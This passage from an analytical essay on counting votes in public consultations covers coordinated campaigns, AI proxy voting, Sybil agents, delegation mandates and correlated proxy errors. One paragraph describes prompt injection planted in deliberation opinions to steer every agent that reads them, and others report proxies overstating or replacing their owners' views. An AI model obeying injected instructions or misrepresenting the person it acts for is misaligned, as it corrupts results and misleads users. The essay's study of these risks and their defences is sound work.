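- Participants can see who wrote the instruction, who paid for it and what it is for.
- They can substantially change the message.
- The organiser is identifiable and follows the same disclosure rules as other political spenders.

They conclude that the commercial tools fail all four conditions. That seems too strong for the third, because they also say that users can edit the drafts. The objection to hidden organisers is more convincing. It also distinguishes the practice they criticise from most unions, whose members know who is advising them and can ignore the advice.

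They would therefore regulate the companies that coordinate the messages rather than the people who post them, and require those companies to register as political action committees do (the US groups that raise money and spend it on elections). An AI company could adopt a simpler version for its own consultations by asking campaigns to declare themselves and say who funds them. Honest groups would have little reason to refuse unless declaring reduced their votes, as it did for Idena's pools.

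### When a genuine group is flagged

Mistaking genuine agreement for coordination can do more damage than random errors. A faulty CAPTCHA probably turns away some people from every side, but a filter for similar votes can remove a group of supporters from just one side. In the opening example, honest voters split 4,900 to 4,600. If a filter wrongly discarded 400 union members from the larger side, then even with no fake accounts, the smaller side would win by 100 votes.

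An attacker could cause such a mistake deliberately by creating accounts that copy the union's votes and share obvious technical traces, so the whole group looks fake. Filters that discard anomalous voters, such as Arena's, would need to guard against this too. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to tell people promptly when a system flags their account and to have a process for correcting mistakes. An organiser could also publish the result with and without the flagged votes, so the public can see whether removing those votes changed the outcome.

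Contacting people directly, as the air regulator did, can provide better evidence than their voting patterns. If an organiser contacted 60 randomly chosen participants from a suspicious group and all 60 confirmed their votes, the rule of three would put the share of stolen names at no more than about 5 per cent. This check works when a campaign has used real people's names without permission and the organiser can reach those people independently. It doesn't work if the attacker controls the email addresses, because an AI agent can easily confirm the votes it cast.

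## How should votes cast by AI proxies be counted?

An AI agent that votes in a consultation may belong to an attacker, but it may also be doing what an honest voter asked. An organiser who rejects all agents shuts out honest voters who use them, but giving each agent a vote lets anyone cast 500 votes by starting 500 copies.

### One delegate per citizen

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. The agent would learn its owner's political views, moral intuitions and preferences about public spending, then read every bill and vote on it. The owner would decide how much freedom to give the agent, and could step in on any question. Lavi argues that direct democracy demands too much of people because nobody has time to study every law. Citizens instead elect representatives every few years and have little say in between.

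*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces the idea of voting by AI proxy to César Hidalgo, who introduced "augmented democracy" in 2018. The idea is also attractive because an agent could vote on each policy separately. Parties offer policies in bundles, so someone who likes one candidate's health policy and the other's tax policy has to give up one of them.

Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues tested whether models can predict such preferences, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models did better than a simple rule that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right Bolsonaro's.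 That rule is a weak baseline, but the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and others from the same period, and current ones would probably do better.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, suggest testing AI proxies on company votes, where few small investors take part. When the fund manager Vanguard offered investors a say in how it voted their shares, only 2 per cent of those eligible accepted. Company votes are also convenient for a first test because each investor's vote counts in proportion to the money invested, so an investor gains nothing by dividing it among ten agents. In a public consultation with one vote per agent, a person with ten agents would have ten times the influence of a person with one.

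AI companies might also want proxies to vote on behalf of people who would otherwise abstain, because low turnout can make the status-quo voting rules described earlier unworkable.

### Why agents can't be counted like people

Lavi would replace "one person, one vote" with "one person, one bot", but doesn't explain how to stop a citizen from running two. Methods for counting people rely on something scarce that an agent lacks, such as a body or a passport. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that people can copy a model and run many instances at once, and that nobody can enforce a limit of one without tying each instance to particular hardware. But that would mean counting computers, so people who owned more of them would get more votes.

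It is also unclear what makes two agents different. An owner could change one word of an agent's instructions and present it as a new agent, or keep the instructions and switch to another model.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was briefly famous in early 2026, shows what happens without a limit. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security firm Wiz got into the site's database and found 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop. According to Fortune (2026), the site also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. If Moltbook had held a vote with one ballot per agent, about 99 per cent of the ballots would have been Sybil votes.

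The alternative is to count people instead of agents. The organiser then needs to know only which person each agent represents, and can accept one ballot per person regardless of how many agents exist or whether some are copies.

### A delegation, step by step

Suppose Maria wants an agent to vote for her in the poll "politics-2026", where her service-specific pseudonym is 7f3a. Here is one way to do this.

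1. The agent creates its own signing key. Maria doesn't give it her secret number *k*, because anyone who had *k* could vote as her in every poll.
2. Maria's phone signs a mandate. This names the agent's key, the polls it may vote in, the questions it must refer back to her and an expiry date.
3. When the poll opens, her phone creates a zero-knowledge proof that the holder of a valid credential has the code 7f3a and has authorised this agent's key.
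4. The agent signs its vote and sends it with the mandate and the proof. The site checks that the mandate covers this poll and hasn't expired.
5. The site records the vote under 7f3a. Any copy of the agent, and any other agent Maria authorises, has to use the same code, so she still has only one ballot.
6. If Maria changes her mind before the poll closes, her phone sends a signed cancellation. The site deletes the agent's vote and refuses any more from it.

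If Maria and her agent both vote, the site should count Maria's vote, even if the agent votes later. Otherwise, the agent could overwrite a choice she made herself. If two of her agents vote, the site should count the vote of the one she authorized more recently.

| Event, in order | Maria's ballot |
|---|---|
| Her agent votes for the chatbot to give its opinion | Give an opinion |
| A copy of the agent votes the same way | Give an opinion (still one vote) |
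| Maria votes for it to lay out the positions | Lay out the positions |
| Her agent votes again for an opinion | Lay out the positions |

This rule works only if the site can tell Maria from her agent. An agent that operates her phone could press the same buttons she does, so the phone might have to check her fingerprint before marking a vote as hers.

Mandates could make votes easier to sell. A buyer could pay 500 people to authorise one agent, which is easier than supervising 500 separate votes. Maria's right to overrule her agent helps only if the buyer can't find out that she has used it, so the site would need to hide replaced votes, as MACI does. The organiser could also limit how many people one operator's agents may represent, but that would affect honest operators too, especially an AI company whose assistant millions of people use.

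### What the new standards and tools cover

Agents often log in as their users, so a service can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that agents identify themselves and prove that they are acting for someone within set limits. It also warns that people who face thousands of permission requests will approve them without thinking. Maria would have this problem if her phone asked about every poll. One mandate for all polls would spare her the requests, but she might forget what she had authorised.

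Delegation gets more complicated when one agent passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth, a common way to let one program act for a user in another, handles a single step well but not a chain of them. No standard they examined covered a delegation from beginning to end. They argue that each step should reduce what the next agent may do. Some systems let people forbid agents from passing permissions on at all. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, a post on the Decentralized Identity Foundation's blog, opposes this practice. A chain of ten agents still produces one ballot under 7f3a, so the dispute matters less for counting votes than for finding out which agent got Maria's vote wrong.

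Other proposals focus on tracing an agent to its owner. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* introduces software meant to help a service identify an agent, who sent it and whether that person authorised its actions. *AgentID Protocol* (2026), a draft internet standard, requires every agent to be traceable to a verified human or organisation. One person with 500 traceable agents would meet that requirement, and so would a company, which isn't entitled to a vote. Many of these standards are unfinished. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of 13 standards written specifically for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain were final.

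World launched its own tool, AgentKit, in March 2026. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports that someone whose irises an Orb has scanned can register one agent or many. According to Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*, the owner adds the address of the agent's digital wallet to a registry on World's blockchain. When the agent visits a website, it signs a short-lived proof that it controls that wallet, and the site looks the wallet up in the registry.

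AgentKit therefore links agents to a person but doesn't limit how many agents that person has. Each service sets its own limit. Exa, a search company, gives each person 100 free searches a month, shared among all their agents, according to its *What is AgentKit?* In June 2026, World offered 500 hats that agents could order for their owners, one per person. Unchained reports that all 500 were claimed and that creating extra agents didn't make anyone eligible for extra hats. A poll could likewise accept only one vote per person.

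AgentKit is less suitable for a secret ballot. According to Exa's documentation, the registry returns an anonymous "humanId" for each wallet. Since every site consults the same registry, two sites would apparently receive the same humanId and could match one person's votes, which a service-specific pseudonym is meant to prevent. The steps Browserbase describes also don't include a mandate, so the site can confirm that a person registered the agent but not that she allowed it to vote.

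In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World engineer says AgentKit will later accept other evidence, such as passports. One person might then be able to enrol twice, so future versions may also need a new check for duplicates.

### Habermolt's 159 agents

The best evidence on how AI proxies behave in practice comes from Habermolt, a public website where agents debate on behalf of their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes the site's first 140 deliberations, which involved 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

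A user's agent first interviews her and keeps notes on her views. It then checks the open deliberations on a schedule she chooses and joins those it thinks it knows enough about. In each one, it writes a short opinion for her, ranks a list of statements that the whole group might accept, and can add one of its own. The Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked lists, then compares the statements two at a time and chooses the one that beats all the others, with a further rule for cases where none does.

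The user may not know that any of this has happened. She can ask for an interview on a topic before her agent takes part, and she can later edit what it wrote. A weekly email shows her the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent her.

Low and colleagues describe no identity check and no defence against people with several accounts. Users can also connect agents they run themselves, which the site treats the same as its own agents. The average deliberation had about 17 opinions, so someone with 18 accounts could outnumber everyone else. The only manipulation risk they warn about is that agents could misrepresent their users and quietly distort the result while participation looked broad, which could happen without an attacker.

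They also measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. Software turned each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists, giving a score of 1 to texts it treated as identical.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes, without asking the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted outside Habermolt | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

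In one deliberation, agents wrote 54 opinions without asking their users, and 36 of the opinions began "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all those agents had substantial notes on their users. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions, and if anything theirs were slightly more alike.

Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic is replacing the user's. Some of the repetition may simply come from Habermolt's instructions to its agents to state a clear position in the first sentence and not to hedge. But agents hosted elsewhere, which could use other models and instructions, were just as similar. The lower figure for interviews is weaker evidence because it comes from only 33 opinions, and people willing to sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

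Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. A common complaint among those who made corrections was that the agent had put their view too strongly. One person changed "essential" to "supporting". If most agents exaggerate this way, adding more agents won't cancel out the error.

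### How a thousand proxies can amount to ten

If 1,000 people each make unrelated mistakes when they vote, most of the mistakes cancel out. Proxies that run on one model may all make the same mistake. The size of this problem depends on *r*, the correlation between the errors of any two proxies. If each proxy's error has variance σ², the variance of the average error of *n* proxies is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

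For *m* independent proxies it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent proxies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 proxies and a correlation *r* of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Adding more proxies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation of errors | 100 proxies | 1,000 proxies | 1 million proxies |
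|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between proxies' errors can make a vote much less accurate. Suppose one proxy in five votes against its owner's wishes, and over many questions the mistakes favour each side equally often. The result of a vote with 1,000 proxies will typically be wrong by about 1.4 percentage points if the errors are independent, but by 14 points if the correlation is 0.1. On a given question, a 14-point error could mean that 17 per cent of the proxies wrongly vote yes and 3 per cent wrongly vote no.

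The formula describes how precisely the proxies measure what their owners want. It doesn't follow that 1,000 people who use proxies should have only ten votes between them.

Habermolt's similarity scores also cannot stand in for *r*. Putting 0.745 into the formula would reduce any number of agents to about 1.3, but the result would be meaningless. Opinions for and against a rule may use many of the same words and so score as similar. Proxies for two people who agree may also write alike without making any errors. Low and colleagues accept that diversity is an imperfect measure of how faithfully agents represent people, and they did not measure *r*.

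To measure it, an organiser could ask a random sample of owners to vote on several questions themselves, without seeing how their proxies had voted. The organiser could also use this sample to correct the result. Suppose 60 per cent of all proxies support a proposal, but in a sample of 400 owners, support is 8 points lower among the owners than among their proxies. The corrected estimate is 52 per cent. If a fifth of the sampled owners disagree with their proxies, the margin of error is about 4 points. The Brazilian study gives some support for combining people and models in this way, since a random sample of people plus a model's predictions estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone.

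### The influence of whoever makes the model

In the opening example, honest voters preferred laying out the positions to giving an opinion by 4,900 to 4,600. Suppose 6,000 of these 9,500 people had used proxies that ran on one model, and the model had wrongly cast 3 per cent of their votes for giving an opinion when they wanted the positions laid out. That would switch 180 votes, and giving an opinion would win by 4,780 to 4,720 despite having less support. This would happen without any fake accounts, and every switched vote would belong to a real person who had chosen to use a proxy.

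The model's maker might cause this without intending or noticing it, just by releasing a new version that is slightly more likely to give opinions. If the maker was also running the consultation, some of the feedback on how its product should behave would come from the product itself. It could let people use proxies from other companies, but the similar scores of Habermolt's outside agents suggest that a mix of models might not help much.

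Outsiders could also influence many proxies at once. Gudiño-Rosero studied prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for a model into text that it will read as part of its work. Habermolt's agents read everyone's opinions before they propose a statement, so one opinion containing such instructions could reach all of them. That would be cheaper than 500 fake accounts, and checking the owners' identities wouldn't stop it. In the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom and developed defences, including software that detects injected instructions. Lavi also worries that agents would learn about politics from online sources that other people can manipulate. AI swarms might then aim their writing at the proxies instead of the public.

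### When proxies are right to agree

It seems right that faithful proxies of people who agree should also agree. If 80 per cent of users want a chatbot to stop adding warnings to recipes, about 80 per cent of their proxies should vote for that, whether or not they run on one model. An organiser who gave these votes less weight because they looked alike would repeat the mistake of the filter that discarded union members' votes. This is a good reason to compare proxies with their owners and not just with one another.

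That comparison gets harder if proxies are supposed to improve on their owners' judgement. Fulay and colleagues hope that AI representatives will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. If such a proxy disagreed with its owner, it might be wrong, or it might have correctly predicted what she would think after a month of study. Asking her wouldn't settle which, and the model's own opinions could be mistaken for her better-informed ones. In a poll on how a chatbot should behave, it seems safer for proxies to follow what their owners have told them and otherwise abstain. Habermolt partly does this by instructing agents to say they have no clear position when their notes give no clear signal.

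An organiser could also count a proxy's vote as, say, half of a personal one, since the owner may never have thought about the question. But this would favour people with time to vote, who are probably over-represented in consultations already. Giving both kinds of vote full weight seems fairer if the owner authorised the proxy for that subject and could overrule it. The organiser should still publish the two totals separately. If most people who voted themselves opposed a change and most proxies supported it, the owners might hold different views from the other voters, or the model might have predicted the owners' views incorrectly. The organiser could find out by asking a random sample of the owners how they would have voted before announcing the result.
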